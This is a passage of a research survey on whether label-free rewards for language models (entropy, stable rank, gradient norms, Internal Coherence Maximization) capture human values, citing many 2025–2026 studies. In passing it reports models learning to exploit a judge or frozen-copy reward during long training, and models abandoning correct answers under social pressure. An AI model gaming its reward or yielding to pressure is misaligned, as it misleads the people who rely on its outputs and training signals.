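SARL scores the layout of the model's reasoning. An embedding model turns each reasoning step into a list of numbers, and a clustering program groups similar steps. Two groups count as linked if a step from one comes directly after a step from the other. The reward is

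reward = C / 2 + 1 / (1 + L)

where C measures how often two groups linked to the same third group are also linked to each other, and L is the average number of links on the shortest path between two groups. Three groups in a chain have C = 0 and L = 4/3, which gives a reward of 0.43. If the first and last groups are linked as well, then C = 1 and L = 1, and the reward is 1.

This formula doesn't refer to what people want, yet scores rose in all five WildBench categories. The biggest gains were in code (from 14.7 to 29.9) and maths (from 16.4 to 26.8). Planning rose by 7 points, creative writing by 4, and information and advice by 3. Better organised reasoning seems to help most with requests that have a right answer, and a little with other requests.

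Models that have already been trained for chat seem to gain almost nothing from confidence rewards. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, trained small models on open-ended prompts with RENT, the mean-entropy reward, and had two judge models compare the results. The RENT-trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct won 50.5% and 51.7% of comparisons with the instruct models they started from, where 50% means no difference. (The paper's limitations section says that its authors did not run RENT, which contradicts their own table, so these figures need some caution.)

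RENT did improve a base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which won 58.0% of comparisons with its untrained version. But the same base model still won 55.8% when Gorbett and Shirazi took the reward from a second model with random parameters, so most of RENT's gain did not depend on information about quality. Their own method rewards responses that a second, trained model finds probable, and it reached 71.4%. That second model had been instruction-trained, so its probabilities probably reflect some human preference data.

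*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) instead rewards a response according to a model's judgement of it in words. It reports that this approach generalizes to open-ended tasks without labels, although the model learns to exploit the judge after long training.

Open-ended tasks can be difficult to train on even with labels. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded reasoning that made each prompt's reference answer more probable. With short maths answers, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, or better. With long answers, including mathematical proofs, it only matched ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, and the model almost stopped reasoning before it answered. Part of the gap between mathematics and open-ended tasks may therefore be due to answer length, whether or not the tasks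 involve values.

In creative writing, flattening a model's probabilities may work better than sharpening them. PowerFlow can do either by raising the model's original probabilities to a power α. Chen and colleagues sharpened base models for mathematics with an α of 4, and flattened instruct models for poems, stories and jokes with an α of 0.5. A power of 0.5 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to total 100%, so three responses at 64%, 32% and 4% become 51%, 36% and 13%.

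Chen and colleagues trained on 300 writing prompts and sampled 30 responses to each of 200 other prompts. The flattened models wrote more varied pieces than the instruct models they came from, and a judge model rated the pieces better. Raising the sampling temperature instead gave more variety but lower quality. Chen and colleagues think that training on human preferences had sharpened the instruct models too much, because people who compare responses tend to pick the more typical one. They also warn that flattening could bring back harmful responses that safety training had made rare.

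PowerFlow uses no labels, but a person who knows what each task is for still has to choose α, because the model's probabilities can't show whether it should be 4 or 0.5. Chen and colleagues could choose because they knew that a maths problem has one right answer and that readers enjoy variety in poems.

### Missing information

There are two separate reasons why confidence might fail to track what people value. One is that the information is missing.

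Suppose Ana and Ben send a model the same request, but Ana prefers response A and Ben prefers response B. A reward computed from the prompt and the response gives each response the same score whoever is asking, so even with a better model it can't rank the responses correctly for both of them.

GPT-4o's score on religious values rose from 37.2% to 72.8% when the prompt included the person's other statements, which gives an idea of how much information can be missing without them. Training on the model's own confidence could not have supplied those statements.

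The argument has two limits. Real prompts often reveal something about the person through wording, language or earlier conversation. Also, although Ana and Ben disagree about A and B, a third response might suit them both, such as asking what they are looking for.

We can work out what sharpening does when the information is missing. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, and the model mirrors this by answering A 60% of the time. A randomly chosen person then agrees with the model with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Sharpening makes the model always answer A.

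| Probability of agreeing with the model | People who prefer A | People who prefer B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model mirrors opinion | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Model always answers A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Model knows each person's preference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A benchmark of average agreement would show an 8-point improvement, even though 40% of people now never get the answer they prefer.

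Sharpening a model's answer to a factual question serves everyone who asks it equally well or badly, but on questions of values it disadvantages particular people, often the same ones each time. If the same 40% of people are in the minority on all ten of a set of values questions, they agree with the model on four before sharpening and none afterwards. If each question divided people independently, hardly anyone would be in the minority every time, and the average person would go from 5.2 agreements to 6. Real opinions probably fall between these two cases, since people's answers to different questions are correlated, as the method of copying similar respondents shows.

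Sharpening can also lower average agreement. If the model's training text overrepresents the minority, the model might answer B 60% of the time. Average agreement then starts at 0.48, and sharpening lowers it to 0.40. Across equal numbers of both kinds of question, the average would stay at exactly 0.50 even though the model's behaviour changed on every question.

An unchanged average is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed for anyone, and Agarwal and colleagues report only average accuracy. It would help to also have the measure Jiang and colleagues use, which is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the groups within a demographic category, such as income or continent, averaged over 13 categories. Llama-3.1-70B and a version of GPT-4o both had an overall accuracy of 63.7%, but they scored 1.94 and 2.87 on this measure, so GPT-4o served some groups noticeably worse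 than others.

### A weak prior

Missing information can't fully explain the result of the entropy test, because each prompt included 52 of the person's own statements. The model had to predict what that person told a survey interviewer, which is a factual question with a recorded answer. The problem must lie in how the model's confidence relates to the right answer.

Take questions with two possible statements. Let c be the probability that the model gives to the statement it favours, the same for every question, and let a be the share of questions on which that statement is right. If the model samples its answers, its accuracy is ca + (1 − c)(1 − a). If it always gives its favourite, its accuracy is a. Full sharpening therefore changes accuracy by

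(1 − c) × (2a − 1)

When c and a are both 0.7, accuracy rises by 12 points. If c stays at 0.7, there is no gain when a is 0.5, and accuracy falls by 6 points when a is 0.4. The gain also disappears as c approaches 1, however often the favourite is right.

A result like the one Agarwal and colleagues found could arise because the model's confidence is a poor guide to the right answer, or because the model was already so confident that training could raise its confidence only slightly.

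They favour the explanation that the model's confidence is poorly aligned with correctness, and the survey data give some support. With no information about the person, GPT-4o's default answers were 10 points less accurate than the most common survey answers, so it was often wrong about what people in general think. It also made poor use of information about individuals. On the refined version, it scored 35.6% when given 200 of a person's statements but 40.7% when given only demographic details, such as age and income. Always picking the most common answer scored 48.7%. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has similar weaknesses, it would often be confident in wrong answers.

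There is also evidence for the second possibility. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave people and models dilemmas about which of two patients should receive a transplant. The models usually matched the majority in clear cases but often departed from it in contested ones. They also chose much more deterministically than people did, tending to settle on one recommendation even where people persistently disagreed. A model that behaves like this on survey questions has little uncertainty left to remove.

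Checking the probabilities Qwen gave each statement before training would show which explanation is right. If its confident answers were no more accurate than its less confident ones, its confidence was poorly aligned with correctness. If nearly all its answers were already confident, training had nothing to sharpen.

In both cases, the entropy reward also ignored useful data already in the prompts, which held 52 statements from each of 900 people, or 46,800 real answers. A training program could hide one of a person's statements, ask the model to predict it from the other 51 and check the prediction. This would probably work well, judging by the results of Jiang and colleagues, but it would no longer be label-free, because the hidden answers record what people value.

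### Could confidence converge on moral truth?

Many philosophers think that moral questions have right answers. If so, a model might come to be more confident in the right moral answers, much as it is with maths problems, and the difference between reasoning and values would be less fundamental than it looks.

This wouldn't affect the tests on individual values, where the right answer is whatever the person said, whether or not it is morally correct. It could matter for contested values, such as who should get the kidney.

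A moral dilemma often has only two options, so mistakes can't spread across many wrong answers as they do in mathematics. People can also reason without error and still reach different conclusions because they weigh values such as loyalty and fairness differently.

Some parts of a moral question are more like questions of fact. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people labelled the same 100 dilemmas. Their agreement on what would be best for the person described had a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On what should be done, kappa was only 0.32 to 0.36. A confidence reward might well help a model work out who would benefit from a decision, but it would probably help much less with weighing the benefits to one person against the harms to others.

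Disagreement doesn't prove that there is no right answer, since people also disagree about hard maths problems. But models seem to respond to pressure differently on moral questions than on factual ones. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) put pressure on nine models to change their answers, sometimes towards the right answer and sometimes away from it. It reports a ratio of 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones, where a ratio close to 1 means that the direction of the pressure made little difference. On questions where at least seven of the nine models had originally agreed, the ratio was 1.77 for facts and 0.94 for morals. So even when most of the models agree on a moral question, they seem to give up the answer that the benchmark counts as right at least as easily as a wrong one.

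More reasoning didn't help GPT-4o resist pressure from a supposed moral authority. It gave way 10% of the time without written reasoning, 32% with a sentence or two of reasoning, and 56% with no limit on length.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen found something similar without any pressure in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026). They asked four models which of ten basic values, such as security or achievement, should guide the advice in a given situation, then scored how well the models' actual advice matched their answers, from 0 to 1. When the models reasoned step by step first, the score fell for three of them (from 0.45 to 0.42 for GPT-4o) and rose slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. Those three models' advice became less consistent with their own stated values, so it is hard to see how rewarding their confidence would lead them to moral truth.

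Popular opinion among people also seems a poor guide to right answers about values, if there are any. *Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) studied a Reddit forum where users judge one another's behaviour. Its system uses a language model to extract the reasons people give and a logic solver to find the verdict most consistent with those reasons. This verdict differed from the most popular one 62% of the time, and independent human evaluators agreed with the system 86% of the time.

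Confidence works better for values that nearly everyone shares, because the training text mostly supports them. Even then, confidence reflects what people have written, and they may be wrong. Most surviving writing from ancient Rome takes slavery for granted. A model trained only on those texts would probably be confident that slavery is acceptable, and a confidence reward would make it more confident. Someone who believes in moral truth would say the model was wrong, and would need evidence or arguments from outside the model to correct it.

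## Does the geometry of hidden states carry a signal about human preferences?

Entropy, confidence and voting rewards all depend on the probabilities a model assigns to tokens or answers. *SR-GRPO* (Tang and Yang, 2025) instead scored responses by the shape of the model's hidden states. Without using any labels, this method gave the preferred response the higher score in 84% of the pairs in a standard preference test. This is some of the strongest evidence that an unsupervised reward can track what people want, so it matters what those pairs contain and which features of a response raise its score.

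### Stable rank

A language model computes a hidden state for every token in every layer. The last layer's hidden states for a response can be stacked into a matrix with one row per token. For a 200-token response from a model with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, the matrix has 200 rows and 4,096 columns.

Each row is an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the matrix's singular values describe how the arrows spread out. The first, σ₁, measures how strongly the arrows line up along the one direction that fits them best. The second does the same for the best direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square:

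stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 11, and the stable rank is 11/9, or 1.22. If they are 2, 2 and √3, the squares still add up to 11, but the stable rank is 11/4, or 2.75, because the total is spread more evenly.

The minimum stable rank is 1, when all the hidden states lie along one line. Tang and Yang describe stable rank as a ratio of variances, but their formula doesn't subtract the average hidden state first, so a direction that all the tokens share counts fully. If the hidden states have equal lengths and their average cosine similarity over all pairs (counting each state paired with itself) is c, the stable rank can't exceed 1/c. An average similarity of 0.5 therefore limits it to 2. A response that gets stuck repeating one word has nearly identical hidden states and a stable rank close to 1.

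### Using stable rank as a reward

SR-GRPO trains a model with GRPO and takes the reward from stable rank:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model reads each response, and a program computes the stable rank of the copy's hidden states.
3. GRPO compares the eight scores and updates the policy.

The frozen copy keeps the scoring rule fixed. If the score came from the policy's own hidden states, every update would change the rule, and the policy's scores could rise because its internal geometry had shifted, even if its writing stayed the same.

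The policy can still exploit a reward computed by a frozen copy of the model by learning to write whatever that copy happens to score highly, as happened when Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty this way. Tang and Yang trained for at most 400 steps, so their results give little evidence about longer runs.

With a frozen copy, stable rank works like an ordinary reward model that nobody had to train, and it too ignores who is asking.

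### Predicting the preferred response

*RewardBench* (2024) is a benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and a scoring method is right if it gives the chosen response the higher score. Guessing gets 50%. Tang and Yang used 2,985 pairs in five categories:

- **Chat** has open-ended requests, with a good response and a clearly weaker one.
- **Chat Hard** has trick questions and responses that differ subtly in how well they follow the instructions.
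- **Safety** tests whether a method favours refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that merely sound dangerous.
- **Code** pairs a correct program with one that has a bug.
- **Math** pairs a reference solution with a model's incorrect one.

The labels come from people or from strong models such as GPT-4, according to *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025). In the Code and Math categories, the chosen response is the correct one, so they test reasoning more than preference.

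| Model that reads the responses | Chat | Chat Hard | Code | Math | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2 | 84.0 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 76.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 87.3 | 85.7 | 73.8 | 66.4 | 66.5 | 76.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 65.4 | 84.6 | 88.0 | 54.6 | 61.8 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.6 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 43.9 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55.1 | 72.9 | 79.3 | 71.1 | 56.4 | 67.0 |

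The best of the five models scored 84%, and the other four scored between 67% and 76%. All the averages are well above chance, and the two chat categories contribute to them along with Code and Math. So stable rank picks up something that people or strong models prefer in ordinary conversation.

Safety, the category closest to a moral judgement, has the lowest average over the five models, at 61%. With Llama, choosing by stable rank gave the wrong response more often than the right one. Asking the models directly worked better. Qwen3-8B scored 87.4% on Safety when it rated each response from 1 to 5, and Llama scored 74.8% when it was asked whether a response was safe and judged by the probability it gave to "Yes" over "No". These models evidently had information about safety that stable rank did not capture.

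The Safety scores also depended on details unrelated to safety. Changing the word before the response from "Answer" to "Assistant" raised accuracy with Phi-3.5-mini from 52.8% to 62.6%.

### What training gained

Tang and Yang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on prompts covering a wide range of topics. Its average over four maths tests rose from 28.0% to 32.4%. More than half of that gain came from AIME 2025, where 3.3% became 13.3%. With 30 problems, that is four solved instead of one. On the other three tests, the average gain was 2.6 points. (The abstract gives the improvement in mathematics as 19%, which seems to be a relative gain over a run with a reward model, not over the untrained model.)

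DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a strong reasoning model's solutions, improved from 58.5% to 64.7% when rewarded for stable rank. But every reward that Tang and Yang tried raised this model's score, and rewarding the probability of the response brought it to 63.8%. Most of the gain was therefore not specific to stable rank.

The evidence on chat comes from *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,024 tasks selected from over a million real conversations between people and chatbots. A language model grades the responses using a checklist written for each task. Tang and Yang used GPT-4o mini as the judge and reported Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Training with stable rank raised the rating of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by 26.2 points and that of the DeepSeek model by 19.0.

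On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 26.2 points means winning about 54% of comparisons, which is a small improvement but more than the other rewards achieved. A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on preference data, gained 7.1 points with the same Qwen model. This is some evidence against the idea that preference labels are always the better source of reward, but it comes from one small reward model in one training setup.

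No people judged these responses. Lin and colleagues found that one of WildBench's metrics correlated at 0.98 with human votes across top-ranking models. That is good evidence that the judge can rank different chatbots, but it doesn't show that people would notice a 26-point difference between two versions of the same small model.

### Does response length explain the result?

Stable rank tends to be lower for longer responses. Across the 5,970 responses in RewardBench, its rank correlation is −0.29 with the number of tokens and −0.37 with the number of sentences. If the preferred response is usually the shorter one, a score that favours brevity will appear to predict preferences even if it measures nothing else.

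Tang and Yang don't report accuracy on pairs of equal length or the accuracy of always picking the shorter response, but two of their other experiments give some evidence about the effect of length.

One experiment used different measures of spread on the same hidden states. One measure was effective rank, which is e raised to the entropy of the singular values after rescaling them to add up to 1. For singular values of 3, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 2.59 and the stable rank is 1.22, because effective rank gives much more weight to the smaller directions. Another measure was the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variance.

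In the other experiment, they cut off each prompt and response after a fixed number of tokens. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Measure | Chat | Chat Hard | Code | Math | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 87.2 | 84.0 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 76.2 | 84.0 |
| Stable rank, first 128 tokens | 78.3 | 63.1 | 24.8 | 70.5 | 76.4 | 62.6 |
| Effective rank | 87.7 | 59.5 | 76.1 | 12.8 | 36.4 | 54.5 |
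| Directions for 95% of variance | 91.2 | 74.9 | 70.0 | 28.0 | 45.5 | 61.9 |

Effective rank scores 12.8% on Math, far below chance, so it must be tracking some difference between the right and wrong answers, but in the wrong direction. That difference is most likely length. Each extra token can add a new small direction, so effective rank tends to grow as a response gets longer. The right answers in Math are reference solutions and the wrong ones are model outputs, which are probably longer. Choosing the response with the lower effective rank would score about 87% on Math, slightly more than stable rank does. Stable rank's success in this category could therefore come mostly from favoring shorter responses.

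Brevity can't account for the Chat result in the same way. If effective rank favours longer responses, its 87.7% on Chat suggests that the better response there is usually the longer one. Stable rank also scored 87%, so it must respond to something besides brevity.

Cutting the text at 128 tokens removes many length differences, because any two responses that run past the limit end up equally long. Accuracy on Chat and Math fell but stayed well above chance. On Chat Hard it dropped by 21 points, so length or later content must matter more there.

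The 24.8% on Code needs another explanation. Tang and Yang say the cut removes critical program logic. But a correct program and its buggy version may be identical up to the bug, so cutting both before that point would give them the same score. If the evaluation counts ties as errors, accuracy can fall well below 50%.

Differences between the models are also evidence against a pure length effect. Always picking the shorter response would give about the same accuracy whichever model processed the text, but stable rank's accuracy on Chat ranged from 55% to 87% across models. The signal therefore also depends heavily on which model supplies the hidden states.

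*RM-Bench* (2024) would allow a cleaner test because the same strong models write both the chosen and the rejected responses, and the benchmark includes versions of each in controlled styles.

### Good writing, and where the signal comes from

Tang and Yang compared stable rank with 37 measures of text quality. Stable rank was higher when each sentence built on the previous one (a correlation of 0.31) and when the response stayed equally relevant to the prompt throughout (0.32). It was lower when the similarity between neighbouring sentences varied more (−0.36). These correlations are moderate, and the strongest accounts for only about 13% of the variation in rank order.

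The paper's examples show the same thing. In one pair, the response with the lower stable rank gets stuck repeating "Image > Image > Image". In another, both responses work out how far a cyclist travels, but the one with the lower stable rank continues with alternative methods after reaching the answer. Nearly everyone would prefer the response with the higher stable rank in both cases. Coherence and freedom from repetition are shared values, and RewardBench mostly tests shared values, because every pair has a single winner.

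Training with self-certainty, a confidence reward, made words such as "but" and "because" rarer. Stable rank differs in a way that may help with reasoning, since it tended to be higher for the response in a pair that had relatively more of these words. But this association mostly disappears in rank correlations (0.07 for contrasting words and zero for causal ones), so a few extreme pairs may have produced it.

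The signal may also come partly from human preference data. The models that read the RewardBench responses had already been trained to follow instructions, which changes the geometry of hidden states. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through three stages of post-training. Effective rank rose during instruction fine-tuning and again during training on preference pairs, then fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

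They computed effective rank over the last tokens of thousands of different texts, while Tang and Yang measured spread within one response, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the results make it plausible that earlier preference training helped create the pattern that stable rank detects. Comparing a base model with its instruct version on the same RewardBench pairs would settle this. If the base model did just as well, preference training couldn't be the source.

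### Other internal signals

*Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives a reward from the model's gradients. For each response, the method computes how the parameters should change to make that response more probable. The size of this change is the gradient norm, and responses with a smaller norm get a higher reward.

This is partly a confidence reward in another form. If a model chooses between two tokens and gives its choice probability p, the gradient with respect to the two raw scores has a size of √2 × (1 − p), which is 0.71 at a probability of 50% and 0.014 at 99%.

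The raw norm also favours long responses. It averaged about 180 for responses of 250 tokens and 90 for responses of 1,000 tokens. Multiplying the norm by the square root of the response length gives about 2,850 in both cases. Without this correction, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to write longer and longer responses and ended up scoring 0.08% on GSM8K, compared with 81.8% with the correction.

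With the correction, Qwen2.5-7B's average on three maths tests rose from 42.6% to 69.8%. Training with real answers reached 67.1%, and self-certainty reached 66.5%. The model's score for following instructions rose only from 35.9% to 37.0%. Wen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work for dialogue or long-form writing.

Other methods look for correct reasoning directly in the hidden states, but they need labels. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the hidden states at the start of a model's reasoning from those at the end, then averages the differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions. It classifies a new solution as correct if its difference is closer to the average for correct solutions than to the average for incorrect ones.

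This method correctly classified 80.9% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to AIME 2024 problems, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4o when it judged the final answers. Using the distances to choose 16 of 64 solutions for voting raised accuracy from 56.7% to 70.0%. On a broader set of questions that included law, finance and the humanities, the method classified only about 60% correctly, even with averages computed from that kind of question.

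It also worked poorly on models trained only to imitate solutions, and better on models trained with reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with right and wrong answers separates the two groups of hidden states. If so, part of the geometric signal comes from an answer key used earlier in training.

In *Right Makes Might*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B so that the hidden states of correct solutions moved closer together at the token just before the answer. This raised the model's average on eight maths benchmarks from 52.0% to 58.2%, but an answer checker first had to identify the correct solutions.

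### Spread and direction

A reward model reads preferences from the direction of a hidden state. It takes the hidden state h at the last token and combines it with a list of learned weights, w:

reward = w · h

The reward is positive if the angle between w and h is less than 90° and negative if it is more. Preference data determines which way w points. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also reports a link between preference labels and how similar a policy's hidden states are in its deeper layers, so these states seem to contain information about preferences.

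Stable rank doesn't depend on the overall orientation of a response's hidden states. If we rotate them all in the same way, every singular value stays the same, and so does the stable rank. Stable rank could still be correlated with preferences, as it is on RewardBench, but it can't indicate which of two responses people prefer when their hidden states are equally spread out.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Puri and Prakash further trained two strong reward models on 1,000 pairs of responses to medical or financial questions, with the harmful advice labelled as the better response. As a control, they trained the same models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses gave sound advice and the more polite one was labelled as better.

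Training on harmful medical advice changed the geometry in almost the same way as training on polite data. In the Llama-based reward model, both shrank the average angle between sound and harmful responses from 27.6° to about 4°. But they had very different effects on the model's preferences. Before training, the model never scored the harmful response higher than the sound one. It did so in 9.5% of pairs after politeness training and in 87.6% after training on harmful medical advice.

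A small rotation separated the polite reward model from the harmful one. Before training, sound advice was 15° closer than harmful advice to the direction that the model rewards. Politeness training reduced that gap to 1.2°, while harmful training put harmful advice closer by 1.1° to 1.4°. Measuring only how tightly the responses were packed together would not have distinguished the two models.

Puri and Prakash measured angles between responses rather than stable rank, and they used reward models rather than chat models. Their control was also imperfect, because the politer answers tended to be vaguer. But their result is a clear case of geometry that changes when a model learns any new preference.

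No independent group seems to have replicated the stable-rank results in the year since they appeared. A replication could add pairs of essays, matched for length and quality, that argue opposite sides of a contested question. Neither side should score consistently higher if stable rank mainly measures good writing. If one side did, we would still need to ask people whether they favour it too.

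## Can a model label its own preference data as well as people do?

Confidence rewards and stable rank score one response at a time. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead had a base model label a whole set of preference data and then trained it on those labels. The trained model agreed with human judges slightly more often than a copy trained on crowdworkers' labels. This is the strongest evidence so far against the simple claim that unsupervised reward signals help with reasoning but not with values.

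### How the search works

The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), turns every task into true-or-false claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It then searches for a set of labels that fit together according to two criteria.

The first is mutual predictability. The program hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the log probabilities.

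The second is logical consistency. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true, and neither can two solutions to the same maths problem with different final answers. The full score is

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities) − number of contradictions

where α sets the weight of the first part and usually starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements about honesty, where the labels false, true, false, true get a high score. A similar case with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose response A invents a refund policy while B admits to not knowing it, and response C hides a fault in a product while D mentions it. The four claims are that A is more honest than B, B is more honest than A, C is more honest than D, and D is more honest than C.

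| Labels | Probability of each label, given the other three | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | 0 | −102 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.30 | 0 | −241 |
| All true | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

In the first set, B and D are labeled honest, which matches what the model learned about honesty in pretraining. The second set reverses every label. The model can partly follow this pattern because it is regular, even though it contradicts the meaning of "honest". The third set follows no single standard, so its labels don't help predict one another.

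Labelling everything true gets the best score of all, because a label is easy to guess when all the others are the same. (The formula counts each contradiction twice, once in each order, but four points is still a small penalty next to an α of 50.) Wen and colleagues found that many contradictions survived when they relied on the penalty alone, so their search also repairs contradictions directly:

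1. The program picks a few claims, usually eight, and labels them at random.
2. It picks another claim, or goes back to one it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, the program tries the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keeps the one with the best score.
4. It accepts the new set of labels if the score has gone up. If the score has fallen by d, it accepts them with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a temperature that falls as the search goes on.

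Occasionally accepting a lower score helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. With the published settings, the program has a 61% chance of accepting a drop of 5 points at the first step and a 2% chance at the thousandth. The search can also recover from a bad start. When all the first eight labels were wrong, accuracy on one test fell only moderately.

An entropy reward would favour a confident answer to a single question regardless of the model's answers to other questions. ICM checks each label against hundreds of others, so it can overturn a confident answer that doesn't fit with them.

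### Scores against human labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3.1 on labels from different sources and compared their accuracy.

| Task | True or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 78.1 (true) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0 (true) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
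| Blog posts: which of two authors is a man? | 80.5 (true) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

On the blog task, self-labelling beat human labelling by a wide margin. Five people who tried the task were right about 60% of the time, so training on their labels would have limited the model's accuracy.

The Alpaca result matters most here because it concerns preferences. The 2.5-point lead is about 23 of the 933 test comparisons. Each human training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority view of four. A single annotator's labels reflect carelessness and personal taste, which ICM's labels don't, so ICM had an advantage in predicting what most people would say. The test can't show whether ICM also predicts what dissenting annotators prefer, because the majority vote removes their views.

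ICM's labels also contain mistakes, but these seem to do less harm than random ones. Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until their accuracy matched that of ICM's labels. Models given the randomly flipped labels as examples in the prompt did clearly worse than models given ICM's.

At first the researchers thought the results were too good to be true. They repeated the experiments with files that contained no labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code on a different model.

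### How hard is it to match human labels?

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) had less success with ICM in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. They ran the official code on Alpaca with settings that the original team confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had finished labelling 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping early would have given a good result but, as with confidence rewards, nobody can tell when to stop without true labels.

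They then tested which parts of ICM accounted for its performance. A prompt with a few randomly labelled examples closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, but the examples still show the model the task and the form of the answer. A simple method that fed the model's own predictions back to it as examples, and removed contradictions between them, closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

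On Alpaca, a prompt containing one randomly labeled example came within a percentage point of the accuracy of prompts with true labels. If true human preference labels add almost nothing to a random one, a label-free method can match them without learning much about preferences. The model already had most of what it needed for the task, and the prompt only had to bring it out.

More data changes the result. The original experiments used about 2,000 training examples. When Shrivastava's team trained on about 30,000 examples from GSM8K and Alpaca, true labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points, while the label-free methods mostly gained nothing and some fell to 50–55%. The team didn't run ICM at this size because it was too slow. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end GPUs, and the computation required grows with the square of the number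 of examples.

Shrivastava and colleagues' explanation is that a few thousand human labels may mostly bring out a standard the model already has, while tens of thousands teach it something new.

They also found that true labels leak into the TruthfulQA result. The consistency rule for that dataset says that two answers to a question must get the same label if their true labels match and different labels otherwise, so the program needs the true labels to apply it. If one of four false answers is obviously false to the model, the rule makes it label the other three false as well. This may have raised the score of 90.9%, which isn't strictly label-free. The rules for GSM8K and Alpaca don't have this flaw.

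### Training an assistant on its own labels

A model that can label preference data can also supply a reward for reinforcement learning. In the first version of their paper, Wen and colleagues took nearly 400,000 pairs of responses from the data that Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku, and discarded the human labels. They used ICM to label 6,000 pairs and trained an initial reward model on them. That model labelled the remaining pairs, and they trained a final reward model on the full set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, the benchmark used to test stable rank, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on the human labels.

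They then trained two assistants from the same base model, one with each reward model. The assistant with the label-free reward won 60% of comparisons. Neither was very good, though. The public version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training, won 92% of its comparisons with the assistant trained on human labels.

A revision from January 2026 repeated the experiment with a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning ran for 250,000 episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task followed by a score. The experiment needed a faster version of the search because the examples were too long to fit into one prompt. This version splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all parts but one, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining part. If two labels contradict each other, the program keeps the one with higher confidence.

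The label-free assistant scored higher on chat and safety than an assistant trained on human labels, but lower on mathematics and code. The experiments with confidence rewards would suggest the opposite.

Wen and colleagues explain that a label-free method can only bring out what the model is already capable of, so it isn't surprising that good external labels do better on tasks with clear right answers, such as mathematical reasoning. Choosing the better of two solutions to a hard problem may require mathematics the model doesn't know, whereas choosing between two chat responses usually requires only a sense of what a clear, polite and safe answer looks like, and pretraining text is full of examples. On this explanation, what matters is whether the model already has the information a label would supply, and it can lack that information for a maths problem as easily as for a question of taste.

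The reward-model results only partly fit this. The figures below are average RewardBench accuracies for reward models trained on ICM's labels.

| Base of the reward model | 512 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63% | 69% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74% | 79% |

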